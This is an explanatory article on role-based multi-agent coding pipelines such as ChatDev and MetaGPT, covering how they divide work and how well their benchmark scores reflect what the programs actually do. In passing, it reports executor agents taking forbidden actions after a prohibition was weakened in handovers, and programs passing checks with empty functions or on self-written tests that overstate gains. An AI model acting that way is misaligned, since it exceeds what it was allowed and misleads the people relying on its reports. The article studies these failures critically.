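# Multi-agent LLM software-development pipelines such as MetaGPT and ChatDev: what they do, and how far their outputs can be checked

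## How role-based pipelines work, and what it means to check their output

In a role-based software pipeline, several AI agents share the work of writing one program, each doing a job borrowed from an ordinary software company. The user types a short request. A product manager agent turns it into a list of requirements, an architect turns the list into a design, a programmer writes the code and a tester tries it out. The user gets a program and, usually, a folder of documents. The two best-known systems appeared in 2023. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has agents write software through paired conversations, while *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) has them write it through structured documents. Research grew quickly after that. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) found 11 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 and 42 from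 2024.

Dividing the work among roles leaves a record of how the code was produced, which a single chatbot answer does not. That record does not necessarily make the code easier to verify, audit or trust, and those three words mean different things.

### From one sentence to a program

An agent is a language model with instructions, a memory of the conversation and, often, tools such as a code runner. It chooses actions to reach a goal and responds to the results, rather than answering once and stopping. Its role is the job its instructions assign it. A pipeline is the fixed or nearly fixed order in which agents with different roles work on one project.

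Qian and colleagues' paper uses a request for Gomoku as its example. In this game, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the first to get five in a row wins. In a plausible run, the product manager agent expands the request into requirements, each stating one thing the finished software must do: the players alternate, nobody can place a stone on an occupied point, a line of exactly five stones wins. The architect reads the list and designs one file for the board, one for the window, and a function that takes the last move and returns the winner, if there is one. The programmer then writes the code for the function. A reviewer agent, which inspects another agent's output and accepts it or asks for changes, reads the code and may find that it ignores diagonals. The tester then writes a test that puts five black stones on a diagonal and checks that the function returns "black".

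The requirements list, the design and the test file are intermediate artefacts, meaning anything the agents produce on the way to the final code. Each is passed to another agent, which often works from the artefact alone, without seeing the discussion that led to it. In many of these systems, the product manager, programmer and reviewer are the same language model given different instructions.

### The waterfall model and the single-agent baseline

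The order of work, which software engineers call the waterfall model, is much older than language models. Developers finish the requirements, then the design, then the code, then the tests, and each phase feeds the next. Royce drew the well-known diagram of it in *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970), based on nine years' work, mostly on spacecraft software. He wrote that carrying it out in that form "is risky and invites failure".

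Royce objected that because testing comes last, people can only analyse the program's behaviour on paper until then, not observe it. If the program proves too slow or too big, fixing it can require changes to the design and the requirements, which puts the project more or less back at its starting point.

Royce still thought the sequence was sound, but he proposed additions to it. He wanted a preliminary design before the detailed analysis, extensive documentation, a pilot version, testers who had not worked on the design, a second person to read all the code, and a customer who commits formally at several points. The agent pipelines have copied much of this, especially the documents and the second reader. They have mostly dropped the customer's later involvement, taking input only at the start. Their second reader is also weaker. Royce wanted a different person to catch errors such as a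 dropped minus sign, but a pipeline often uses the same model in a different role, and it may well miss what it missed before.

Any pipeline should also be compared with a single-agent baseline, in which one agent or one prompt does the same task with no division into roles. Pipelines take more time and use more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so they need to produce better results to justify the difference. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, advises developers to try a single call to the model first and to add coordination when the task needs it.

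Of the 114 academic and industry studies that Rasheed and colleagues reviewed, only 29 gave reasons for building pipelines. Twelve mentioned better performance and nine mentioned handling complex tasks. None of the review's nine categories of reasons is ease of checking or auditing the result. Checkability seems to be something the builders of particular systems argue for, more than the reason the field exists.

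### Four things "checkable" can mean

The least demanding way to check the output is to see whether the program runs. For a Gomoku game, this means the window opens and nothing crashes. This check is easy to automate because it requires no knowledge of Gomoku, but it isn't very informative, since a game that never declares a winner can also pass.

Whether the program does what the user asked is harder, because something has to decide what the right behaviour is. Testers call that something a test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as a partial function *D* from sequences of test activity (things done to the program, and observations of its response) to true or false. "Partial" means that for some sequences the oracle gives no verdict. They measure *D* against a ground truth *G*, an imaginary oracle that is always right:

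- *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*: it never approves wrong behaviour.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*: it never rejects right behaviour.

In general, no test oracle achieves both. The tester's diagonal test is an oracle for only one game position.

Barr and colleagues distinguish specified test oracles, which check a program against a formal specification, from derived ones, which people obtain from other material such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Implicit oracles catch only obvious failures, such as crashes. When none of these is available, a person has to check the output. A new Gomoku program has no earlier version and no formal specification, so the tester agent takes its expected results from the requirements that another agent wrote, or from what the model learned about the game in training. An error in either source carries over to the tests.

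Auditing a program means reconstructing how it came about, including, for example, which agent decided that six stones in a row do not win and which reviewer let that through. An auditor needs the log for this, the full record of what the agents wrote and did in one run. Ge and colleagues retell a case from Anthropic, whose Claude Research system splits a question among several searching agents. Users complained that it missed readily available information. The engineers could not tell whether the cause was poor queries, poor choice of sources or failing tools until they added tracing to the live system. Even a complete log does not guarantee that the program works.

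Finally, trust concerns whether users have good reason to rely on the program. How far passing tests justify that reliance depends on who wrote them. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), language models built agents for business tasks and wrote their own tests to guide improvements. In the 13 analysed builds by Claude Opus 4.8, the score on the model's own tests rose by an average of 16.9 points, while the score on tests it had never seen rose by 3.2. The model's own tests were usually right about the direction of change (the two scores moved the same way in 10 of the 11 cases where both moved), but they greatly overstated the size of the gain.

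### The right program for the wrong document

"Does what the user asked" can mean two things. In engineering, verification means checking a program against its requirements document, and validation means checking whether it meets the user's actual need. In Gomoku, for example, a line of six stones wins under one common set of rules, but under another only a line of exactly five wins. The user didn't say which rules to use. If the product manager agent writes "exactly five", the design, code and tests can all follow that rule, and the game will still look broken to a user who grew up with the other rules.

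Hong and colleagues include a starker example, apparently by accident. Their demonstration begins with a request for a drawing app, but the requirements document describes a colour meter, a tool that displays the colour values of points on the screen. The architect agent also designed a colour meter, and under the heading for anything unclear it wrote that the requirement was clear. The paper most likely mixes up two demonstrations, since the last picture does show a drawing app, so the example isn't evidence of how often MetaGPT misreads requests. It does show that an architect agent that reads only the requirements document can report that the document is clear but cannot detect that it answers a different request.

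### The argument for dividing the work

Proponents of role-based pipelines start from the observation that a language model asked to write a whole program at once leaves functions unfinished, omits dependencies and makes mistakes that go unchecked. Hong and colleagues attribute much of this to vague tasks. They argue that narrow tasks, such as analysing the requirements or choosing the software packages, guide the model in a way that broad ones cannot.

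Qian and colleagues write that their chain of steps offers "a transparent view of the entire software development process", so that people can examine the intermediate solutions and spot problems. A requirements list is short and in plain language, so somebody who cannot read Python can still object to wording such as "exactly five".

Every handover is also a natural place for a review. If a reviewer catches the wrong rule before the architect starts, only one line has to change. Otherwise, a design, some code and a set of tests have to be corrected too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, repeats this claim in a strong form, stating that agents in MetaGPT can verify the process step by step, "significantly reducing errors".

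### The doubt

A reviewer that compares the code with the design and the design with the requirements checks only whether they are consistent with one another. If the requirements contain a mistake, a design and code that follow them will still pass every comparison. A user may then take the approvals for independent evidence, even though they all depend on the same requirements.

The other worry is that requirements can get lost or changed in handovers. The architect shortens "exactly five" to "five in a row", and the programmer reasonably writes a function that accepts five or more. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) notes that a requirement passes through several model-written messages before it constrains the final action, and it can disappear or change in any of them. Hong and colleagues anticipated this problem. They compare free conversation between agents to the telephone game, in which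 a whispered sentence gets garbled as it is passed along, and they give every document a fixed format to prevent this.

A fixed format helps only if it preserves a requirement's force as well as its wording. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on invented office tasks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. A reviewer agent correctly noted a condition that forbade some action, for example that a document still lacked security approval. Another model call wrote the handover, and an executor agent acted on it without seeing the full policy. After a simulated chain of summaries, the handover had weakened or lost the condition in 97.2% of cases, and the executor chose a forbidden action in 31.9%. Neither happened when the experimenters passed the condition on intact. The weakened handovers often still mentioned the missing approval, but treated it as a formality.

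Sun and colleagues also replayed a set of damaged handovers with an added instruction to check authorisation first. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although the handovers were just as damaged as before. Checking only a pipeline's final result can therefore miss damage in its handovers. The percentages do not estimate how often an ordinary coding pipeline loses a rule, because several of the handover conditions deliberately put pressure on the requirement, and the tasks involved office approvals rather than software designs.

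Tests in which agents actually built software showed milder losses. In one setup that Srivastava and colleagues used, a coding agent saw only a coordinating agent's written instructions, and the exact names of input and output fields were lost in about 10% of builds. The strongest models did not have this problem. This kind of loss may therefore shrink as models improve, but that would not fix a mistake that every agent passes on unchanged.

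### Four questions to ask of a pipeline

Donato, Hagar-Dent and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems*, compared a pipeline with its baseline on 12 real Java projects. They prepared a requirements document for each project and had OpenAI's GPT-5 write the software in three ways: from a single prompt, through role agents working in sequence, and through role agents with an assessment step that sent problems back for repair up to ten times.

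| Approach | Classes that compile at once | Original project's scenarios that appear in the new code | Average cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 31% | 61% | $0.20–0.28 |
| Role agents in sequence | 22% | 55% | $0.71–1.40 |
| Role agents with assessment | 40% | 78% | $0.56–1.05 |

Dividing the work did not help by itself. The plain sequence did worse than a single prompt on both measures and cost several times as much. The summaries that agents passed along named 84% to 91% of the files they had changed, so the handovers were not obviously to blame. The version with assessment did best, but it ran on different software (a later release of ChatDev), so the assessment step may not explain all of the improvement.

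Four questions help in interpreting a result like this, and they apply to any such system: what the pipeline produces, what that output can be checked against, who or what checks it, and what the check catches and misses. Here the pipeline produced a Java project, and an agent checked it against a requirements document that GPT-5 had written from the original project's description and code comments. The agent read the code but never ran a compiler, so it could catch a requirement that nobody had implemented but had no systematic way to catch a missing import or a call to a method that did not exist. In the best version, 60% of the classes did not compile.

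## ChatDev: software written through paired conversations

The better pipeline in that Java comparison ran on a recent release of ChatDev. In the original 2023 system, agents talk only in pairs. At each step, two agents talk until they agree on a result, which goes to the next pair. Qian and colleagues chose pairs because larger groups need complicated rules about who talks to whom, and two agents reach agreement more easily.

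### The chat chain

ChatDev splits development into design, coding and testing phases, with five subtasks in all. Design is a single subtask. Coding consists of writing a first version and then completing whatever the programmer left unfinished. Testing consists of code review, in which an agent reads the code, and system testing, in which the program runs.

Every subtask has an instructor agent and an assistant agent. The instructor states what to do, and the assistant replies with a solution, which is text in the design phase and code after that. If the task is to build a Gomoku game, a "CEO" agent and a "CTO" agent might first agree on a desktop game with a 15-by-15 board. Later, a reviewer agent might tell the programmer agent that the function that checks for a winner ignores diagonals, and the programmer would send back a corrected version.

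In Qian and colleagues' notation, the chat chain is a sequence of phases, each phase is a sequence of subtasks, and each subtask is a solution taken from a conversation. For a subtask *T* with instructor *I* and assistant *A*, this comes to:

*T* = τ(⟨*I* → *A*, *A* ⇝ *I*⟩↻)

The straight arrow stands for an instruction and the wavy one for a reply. The loop sign means the exchange repeats, and τ (tau) extracts the agreed solution from the conversation.

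People write the prompts that open each subtask, and the two agents then talk without supervision. The agents can easily swap roles, repeat instructions or send empty replies, so the opening prompts specify each agent's role, tools and message format, and when to stop.

A subtask ends after two modifications that leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds, whether or not the code is correct. The agents can therefore stop because they both overlooked a bug, or reach the end of the tenth round with a known fault still unfixed.

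ChatDev's agents remember their whole conversation within a phase, but only the solutions, which Qian and colleagues call long-term memory, carry over to later phases. Passing on less text helped because the models of 2023 could read only a limited amount at once, and it also keeps agents focused on their own task. However, agents in later phases don't see the reasons behind earlier decisions. If the CEO and CTO agents argued about whether six stones should win, the reviewer agent sees only the wording they settled on.

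### Asking before answering

A language model hallucinates when it produces something false or baseless. Qian and colleagues apply the term to programs that are incomplete, don't run or don't meet the request. They blame many of these failures on vague instructions. A programmer agent told only to "fix the imports", for example, has to guess which ones.

ChatDev's remedy, "communicative dehallucination", briefly reverses the roles. The assistant asks the instructor for details, such as the exact name of an external package and the class needed from it, and changes the code only after the instructor replies. Each exchange deals with one concrete issue, so a program with several problems needs several rounds. ChatDev uses the method in code completion, code review and system testing.

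The instructor is usually the same model with a different prompt, so its more specific answer may still be wrong. System testing adds information from outside the model by showing the agents the error messages that appear when the program runs. The most frequent error in system testing was a missing module (45.76%), followed by undefined names and failed imports (15.25% each). System testing is mostly an implicit oracle, meaning it detects crashes and similar failures without checking whether the output is correct, so a Gomoku game that announces the wrong winner would usually pass.

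The code reviewer could in principle catch that mistake by reading the code, but the most common topic in its discussions with the programmer was unimplemented methods, at 34.85%.

### The 2023 evaluation

Qian and colleagues created the Software Requirement Description Dataset (SRDD) because no public dataset of software requests for agents existed. It contains 1,200 short task prompts in 40 subcategories, covering education, work, life, games and creation. They started from existing software descriptions, had a language model generate more, and refined the results with human guidance. SRDD later became the most frequently used benchmark for generating whole programs, according to Yin, Gao and colleagues (2025) in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks*.

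The original comparison ran three systems on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT:

| System | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer (single agent) | 0.502 | 0.358 | 0.789 | 0.142 |
| MetaGPT | 0.483 | 0.415 | 0.760 | 0.152 |
| ChatDev | 0.560 | 0.880 | 0.802 | 0.395 |

Completeness is the share of programs without placeholder code, such as a function that contains only the note "TODO". Executability is the share that compile and run. For consistency, an embedding model converts the request and the code into two lists of numbers. The model is designed to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is higher when they are more alike. Qian and colleagues remove comments from the code first, since a comment can repeat the request.

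Quality is the product of the three. For ChatDev, 0.56 × 0.88 = 0.4928, and 0.4928 × 0.8021 = 0.3953.

The 39.5% figure is a product of three averages, the third of which isn't a share of programs, so it doesn't mean that 39.5% of the programs were good. The other two averages don't show how many programs were both complete and running. With 56% complete and 88% running, anywhere from 44% to 56% could have been both.

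In pairwise comparisons, human judges also preferred ChatDev's program to GPT-Engineer's in 90% of cases and to MetaGPT's in 88%, while GPT-4 preferred it in 77% and 57%. This is evidence that ChatDev's programs were more appealing, but a preferred program can still do the wrong thing. ChatDev took 148 seconds and used about 23,000 tokens per program, compared with 16 seconds and about 7,200 tokens for GPT-Engineer, the single agent.

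### Why the scores don't test behaviour

Suppose ChatDev writes a Gomoku game that opens a window and lets the players take turns but never declares a winner. It scores 1 for completeness because it has no placeholders, and 1 for executability because it runs. Its code uses many words like "board", "player" and "stone", so its consistency is probably around 0.8, which makes its quality about 0.8 too. A game with correct rules would score about the same.

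Qian and colleagues measured software this way because they considered it impractical to write test cases for so many kinds of program, especially ones with complex interfaces or unpredictable feedback. *E2Edev* (2025), which introduces a benchmark with behavioural tests, argues that vague task prompts like SRDD's make it hard to verify whether a program meets the user's requirements.

In *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Collaboration Networks for Software Development*, Hu, Cai and colleagues (2024) did write tests, though for a narrower range of software. They specified 53 games and websites in detail, with 616 requirements and a test for each. Two engineers also used the generated programs and judged by hand which requirements each one met. The test results had a correlation of 0.99 with the engineers' judgments, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlations for ChatDev's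 quality and consistency scores were 0.30 and 0.26. One program met 2 of its 13 requirements but scored 0.89 on the older metrics.

Hu and colleagues were promoting their own benchmark and compared only four systems, but a gap that wide would take a lot of bias to produce.

Consistency is the weakest of the three measures. It ranges only from 0.76 to 0.80 in the 2023 results, so it hardly affects the ranking. ChatDev's quality score is 2.6 times MetaGPT's, and would be 2.5 times without consistency in the formula. The pattern is even clearer in Yin and colleagues' tests of seven newer agent frameworks on all 1,200 tasks. OpenHands and the third iteration of SE-Agent both scored 0.79 for consistency, although every OpenHands program ran and only 26% of SE-Agent's did.

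Executability has a different problem, which ChatDev's own team later described. Qiu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Saving*, point out that a program can define all the right functions, leave them empty and still compile and run, which inflates the score. They also compared ChatDev with a plain GPT-3.5 prompt on part of SRDD, a baseline missing from the 2023 results. The plain prompt did better, with 86% of its programs running against 37% of ChatDev's. Its overall quality was 0.184 against 0.151. (This version of quality also counts lines of code, so the numbers aren't comparable with 0.395.)

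These metrics don't show whether the plain prompt wrote better software. ChatDev's programs were about twice as long, which Qiu and colleagues treat as a sign of fuller implementation. The short programs may have run because they did very little, or ChatDev's extra code may have added errors rather than features. On Hu and colleagues' requirement tests, where both used GPT-4o mini, ChatDev roughly tied with the plain model on websites and did better on games.

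Qian and colleagues acknowledge some of these weaknesses, warning that people may overestimate what the agents can do because they often implement only simple logic. A vague request for a Snake game produces a basic one, and an information management system may return fixed values instead of querying a database. That fault would pass all three measures unless the programmer agent labelled the values "TODO". The researchers recommend detailed requirements, consider the technology better suited to prototypes than to complex real-world applications, and want future evaluations to cover functionality, robustness and safety.

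### What each part contributes

Qian and colleagues also stopped the chain early to see what each subtask adds:

| Chain stops after | Completeness | Executability | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 0.410 | 0.770 | 0.251 |
| Code completion | 0.625 | 0.740 | 0.369 |
| Code review | 0.575 | 0.810 | 0.372 |
| System testing (full chain) | 0.560 | 0.880 | 0.395 |

Most of the gain comes from code completion, the step that fills in placeholders. The two checking steps that follow raise executability from 0.74 to 0.88 but lower completeness from 0.625 to 0.56, so more programs run but more have unfinished parts. The programmer agent may sometimes replace a function it can't fix with an empty one, or add new functions during repairs without finishing them. A user who only checks whether the program opens would see the improvement but miss the unfinished parts.

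In the 2023 evaluation, code review raised the quality score by only 0.003. *Tokenomics* (2026) measured ChatDev running on GPT-5 for 30 tasks and found that review used 59.4% of all tokens. The two results come from very different models, and the quality score reflects a bug fix only if the bug had stopped the program from running, so review may do more good than the table suggests.

Two further experiments removed a mechanism and kept the rest of the chain. Without communicative dehallucination, quality fell from 0.395 to 0.309, mainly because completeness dropped to 0.47. Without role descriptions in the agents' prompts, it fell to 0.221, and only 58% of programs ran. (Multiplying the printed components gives slightly higher values, 0.315 and 0.231.)

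The experiment behind the second result removed the role descriptions but kept the second agent, so Qian and colleagues seem to go too far in reading the result as a sign of how much multi-agent cooperation matters. They explain that a programmer told to prefer graphical interfaces builds them, while one without that instruction writes command-line programs, and that a reviewer told to look carefully for bugs gives more specific feedback. These effects come from the instructions in the prompts, which a single agent could also receive.

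### Is the process transparent?

*Think-on-Process* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which ChatDev's lead author co-wrote, repeats the claim that the chain gives a transparent view of development, stating that users can see every detailed task clearly and inspect it later.

ChatDev's agents converse mostly in ordinary language and in a known order. From July 2023, users could watch the log live or replay it, and from that September a person could take over the reviewer's role, according to the project's code repository, OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0* (2026). Someone whose Gomoku game wrongly counts six stones in a row as a win can go back to the design conversation and see whether the agents ever discussed the rule. Researchers at Berkeley later used ChatDev's logs to classify its failures.

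But the 2023 paper shows only that the log of the agents' messages is available. Qian and colleagues scored the programs and sorted the messages by topic, but they didn't test whether people find faults more easily with the log than without it. An average run also used about 23,000 tokens to produce 144 lines of code. Some of those tokens are text the model read more than once, but for many questions it would still be quicker to read the program than the log.

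The chain also keeps its records in chronological order. An auditor can see that the design came before the code, but has to work out which sentence of the design led to which function. Some functions have no such sentence. Qian and colleagues noticed that agents often add features on their own initiative, such as a graphical interface or rising difficulty in a game. They see this as a possible benefit, and users may well like the additions, but each one is code without a requirement behind it. The log can show which agent proposed it, but not whether the user wants it.

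### ChatDev in 2026

Critics of the original design mostly objected to its rigidity. Lin and colleagues argued that different projects need different sequences of phases. In preliminary trials for *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025), Zeng, Li and colleagues found that ChatDev's and MetaGPT's agents couldn't freely run the system commands needed to set up a working environment, which hurt their code on complex tasks. The researchers also called ChatDev's metrics superficial.

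The project moved away from the fixed chain in steps, which OpenBMB lists by date. From January 2024, agents could reuse shortcuts learned from earlier tasks. In June 2024, a version called MacNet replaced the chain with a network that could connect more than a thousand agents. In May 2025, the team introduced a central "puppeteer", trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), that decides which agent acts next. This design uses computing power more efficiently, but the order of work is no longer known in advance, so an auditor also has to reconstruct the puppeteer's choices.

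ChatDev 2.0, released on January 7, 2026, replaced the simulated software company with a general platform for building teams of agents, also called DevAll. Users assemble a team by dragging boxes onto a canvas and connecting them. The teams can write research reports, draw charts or build 3D models. The 2023 pipeline remains available in a separate legacy version and as one of the platform's ready-made workflows.

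Yao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *ChatDev 2.0*, rebuilt the old pipeline on the new platform and compared the two versions on SRDD, using GPT-4o for both. The original system now scored 0.967 for completeness, 0.838 for executability and 0.792 for consistency. The rebuilt one scored 0.983, 0.825 and 0.776. (The paper reports overall scores of 0.657 and 0.651, although the components multiply to 0.641 and 0.629.)

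With a better model than GPT-3.5, placeholders almost disappeared, but the other two scores were slightly lower than in 2023. Completeness scores now leave little room to distinguish one system from another, and consistency scores never left much. Three years later, the project still evaluated its pipeline with the same three measures, none of which tests what a program does.

The new platform offers more to inspect. Yao and colleagues describe downloadable records for every box in the workflow, including messages, files and token use. A "Human" box pauses the work until a person responds, and a "Python" box runs code. Someone building a workflow could use these boxes to make the agents wait for approval of the requirements, or to run tests that no agent wrote, but would have to add such checks themselves. Yao and colleagues plan to study how efficiently people build workflows and how easily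 they learn to. Those studies would not show whether the extra records help anyone catch a faulty program.

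## MetaGPT: software written through structured documents

MetaGPT's agents write documents for one another instead of talking. Hong and colleagues considered conversation between agents wasteful, and parodied it with a product manager who says hello and an architect who asks about lunch. They modeled their alternative on the standard operating procedures used by many companies, which set out in writing who does what, in what order, and what each person must hand over. MetaGPT builds such a procedure into its agents' prompts.

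### Who writes what

The procedure has five roles: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality assurance (QA) engineer. Each agent's prompt gives it a name, a goal and some constraints. The product manager can search the web, and the engineer can run code.

| Artefact | Producer | Main reader |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements document: goals, user stories, competing products, list of requirements | Product manager | Architect |
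| System design: file list, data structures, interface definitions | Architect | Project manager, engineer |
| Sequence diagram: which part of the program calls which, and when | Architect | Engineer |
| Task list: one task for each code file | Project manager | Engineer |
| Code | Engineer | QA engineer |
| Unit tests | QA engineer | QA engineer, to find and fix bugs |

For Gomoku, the requirements document might contain the user story "As a player, I want the game to announce the winner". The architect might then plan a `board.py` file with a `check_winner` function that takes the position of the last stone and returns a colour. The sequence diagram would show the game window calling that function after every move. By the time the engineer starts on `board.py`, its functions already have names, inputs and outputs.

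Some of this is easy to check with a short script, which could confirm that `board.py` exists and that `check_winner` takes the right inputs. But a person has to read a user story to tell whether it describes what the user wanted. Hong and colleagues state that their procedure lets agents verify intermediate results and reduce errors, but they didn't count the errors that agents caught in the documents.

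The documents are also long. Across 70 test projects, MetaGPT wrote an average of 240 lines of documents and 192 lines of code. Users who find a mistake can't easily step in. Hong and colleagues list users' trouble with interrupting an agent, or choosing where it should start, as a key challenge. Someone who objects to "exactly five" in the requirements, for example, would want to stop the run, change that line and continue from there.

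### A shared pool of messages

MetaGPT's agents put their documents in a shared message pool, where any other agent can look them up, whereas ChatDev passes each agreed solution along a chain. Because reading everything would overload them, each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs. The architect, for example, subscribes to the requirements document and can mostly ignore the QA engineer's output. An agent starts work only when it has received all the documents it depends on.

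The pool offers some protection against requirements being distorted as agents pass them on. If the architect shortens "exactly five" to "five in a row", the engineer can still read the original requirement in the pool. But the engineer has to notice the difference, and Hong and colleagues didn't test how often it does.

### The engineer tests its own code

In the first versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewed code only by reading it and overlooked errors, so Hong and colleagues added "executable feedback". The engineer agent writes the code, writes unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of it), and runs them. If a test fails, the engineer looks through its earlier messages, compares the code with the requirements and the design, and tries again. It stops when the tests pass or after three retries.

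A unit test includes an expected result, so it can catch wrong answers as well as crashes, while ChatDev's system testing mostly catches crashes. But MetaGPT's engineer agent writes both the code and its tests. If it omits diagonals from `check_winner`, it may omit them from the tests too. If it misinterprets "exactly five", the code's output and the tests' expected result will be the same wrong winner, so the tests will pass.

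A separate QA engineer agent writes its own tests later. In Hong and colleagues' demonstration, it wrote two tests for code that lets the user choose a colour. One checks that the colour is black at the start. The other sets the colour to white directly and checks that it is now white. Neither opens the dialog box where a user would choose a colour, so both could pass even if the dialog box were broken. As printed, the tests wouldn't run, because the line that imports the code under test is only a comment.

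### HumanEval and MBPP

The strongest evidence for executable feedback comes from two benchmarks whose tests the agents didn't write. HumanEval has 164 handwritten programming tasks, each describing a single function and including a reference solution and tests. MBPP has 427 short Python tasks on basic concepts and the standard library, also with tests.

The usual score is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task passes its tests. If a system makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them pass, the estimate for that task is:

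pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*, so the fraction is the share of picks that contain only failures. For *k* = 1, the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, the share of attempts that pass. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

MetaGPT, running on GPT-4, reached a pass@1 of 85.9% on HumanEval and 87.7% on MBPP, which Hong and colleagues reported as the best results up to then. Executable feedback added 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP, or about 7 and 23 more solved tasks. Self-written tests can therefore improve code as measured by the benchmarks' own tests, even though they share the engineer's misunderstandings.

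The benefit of the roles and documents is much less clear. Hong and colleagues compared MetaGPT with the 67% that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 on HumanEval, but they also ran GPT-4 themselves, five times in each of several setups:

| System | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI's figure | 67% |
| GPT-4, answer used as it came | 72.4% |
| GPT-4, code extracted from the answer | 81.2% |
| MetaGPT without executable feedback | 81.7% |
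| MetaGPT | 85.9% |

The 81.7% is the full score minus the 4.2 points. Once a script separated the code from the surrounding text, plain GPT-4 did about as well as a whole team that didn't run its code. Nearly all of the remaining advantage came from running tests, which a single agent can do too. HumanEval isn't a fair test of the documents, though, because its tasks already specify the function, which leaves a product manager or an architect little to add.

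### Seven small programs

To test whole programs, Hong and colleagues created SoftwareDev, a set of 70 tasks that includes small games, image processing and data visualisation. Some prompts are as short as "Create a snake game", while others specify the packages to use. The comparison with ChatDev used seven of the 70 tasks: five games, a viewer for Excel files and a customer database.

| Measure | ChatDev | MetaGPT without executable feedback | MetaGPT |
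|---|---|---|---|
| Executability (1 to 4) | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Human corrections per program | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 194.6 | 251.4 |
| Tokens | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |
| Running time in seconds | 762 | 503 | 541 |

People graded each program's executability on a scale where 1 means it failed, 2 means it ran, 3 means it mostly did what they expected, and 4 means it was flawless. A human correction is a manual repair, typically of up to three lines, such as fixing an import or a wrong class name.

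In the task-by-task grades, MetaGPT scored higher than ChatDev on six of the seven tasks and tied on the other, the Excel viewer. If the two systems had been equally likely to win each of those six, MetaGPT would have had a 1 in 64 chance of winning them all. So MetaGPT probably produced higher-graded programs than ChatDev for tasks like these, with the versions and graders of the time.

The size of MetaGPT's lead is less certain. The task-by-task grades average 3.9 for MetaGPT and 2.1 for ChatDev, which doesn't match the main results, where MetaGPT scores 3.75. Seven whole-number grades can't average 3.75 (26/7 is 3.71 and 27/7 is 3.86), so the main results must come from a different set of grades. Without executable feedback, MetaGPT averaged 3.67 in the small comparison and 3.36 over all 70 tasks, which suggests that the chosen tasks were easier than the rest. The same version needed 2.25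 corrections per program in the small comparison but only 0.51 over the full set, excluding programs that failed completely. Hong and colleagues don't report how many people graded the programs or whether the graders knew which system had written each one.

The sample is also too small to show whether executable feedback raised executability. Changing one program's grade by one point moves the seven-program average by 0.14, which is more than the reported gain of 0.08. The drop in corrections from 2.25 to 0.83 is more believable because it is larger and fits the HumanEval result.

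### Adding the roles one at a time

Hong and colleagues also removed roles to see what each one contributes:

| Team | Executability | Human corrections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

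The scores favor dividing the work, but each row averages only two tasks. The engineer alone failed both, and the full team got top marks on both. Grading one program one grade higher or lower would change a row's average by half a point, which is as much difference as the architect made when it joined the engineer and the product manager. The results justify a larger experiment, but they can't show how much any one role contributes.

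The engineer alone also isn't a strong single-agent baseline. In the full system, the engineer fills in files and functions that other agents have planned. Removing the plan shows that this agent depends on it, but a single agent instructed to plan, write and test might do much better. The experiment also leaves out the QA engineer, so it doesn't show what the one role devoted to testing adds.

In the full team's row, the programs scored a "flawless" 4.0 but needed an average of 2.5 corrections each. Likewise, in the 70-task results, the snake and brick breaker games each scored 4 although somebody had to correct a type error. The graders seem to have repaired programs before scoring them, which matters a great deal for the comparison with ChatDev.

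### Two papers, two winners

Qian and colleagues tested the same two systems and found the reverse.

| | MetaGPT's authors | ChatDev's authors |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 (for MetaGPT) | GPT-3.5 |
| Tasks | Seven from SoftwareDev | Prompts from SRDD, in 40 subcategories |
| Meaning of "executability" | Human grade from 1 to 4 | Share of programs that compile and run directly |
| MetaGPT's executability | 3.75 | 0.41 |
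| ChatDev's executability | 2.25 | 0.88 |
| MetaGPT's lines of code | 251 | 153 |
| ChatDev's lines of code | 78 | 144 |

The model accounts for some of this. When Hong and colleagues switched MetaGPT from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 on five tasks, its executability fell from 3.8 to 2.8 and corrections rose from 1.2 to 2.4. They don't state which model ChatDev used in their comparison. ChatDev took about five times as long per program there as in Qian and colleagues' GPT-3.5 test, so it was probably running on a slower model.

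The two measures can also rank programs differently. A MetaGPT program with one missing import could earn a 4 from Hong and colleagues' graders after someone added the line, but it would fail under Qian and colleagues' measure. That measure suits their own system, ChatDev, whose system testing targets this kind of error. A basic Snake game that runs but does little would count as a full success under Qian and colleagues' measure and get a 2 from Hong and colleagues' graders.

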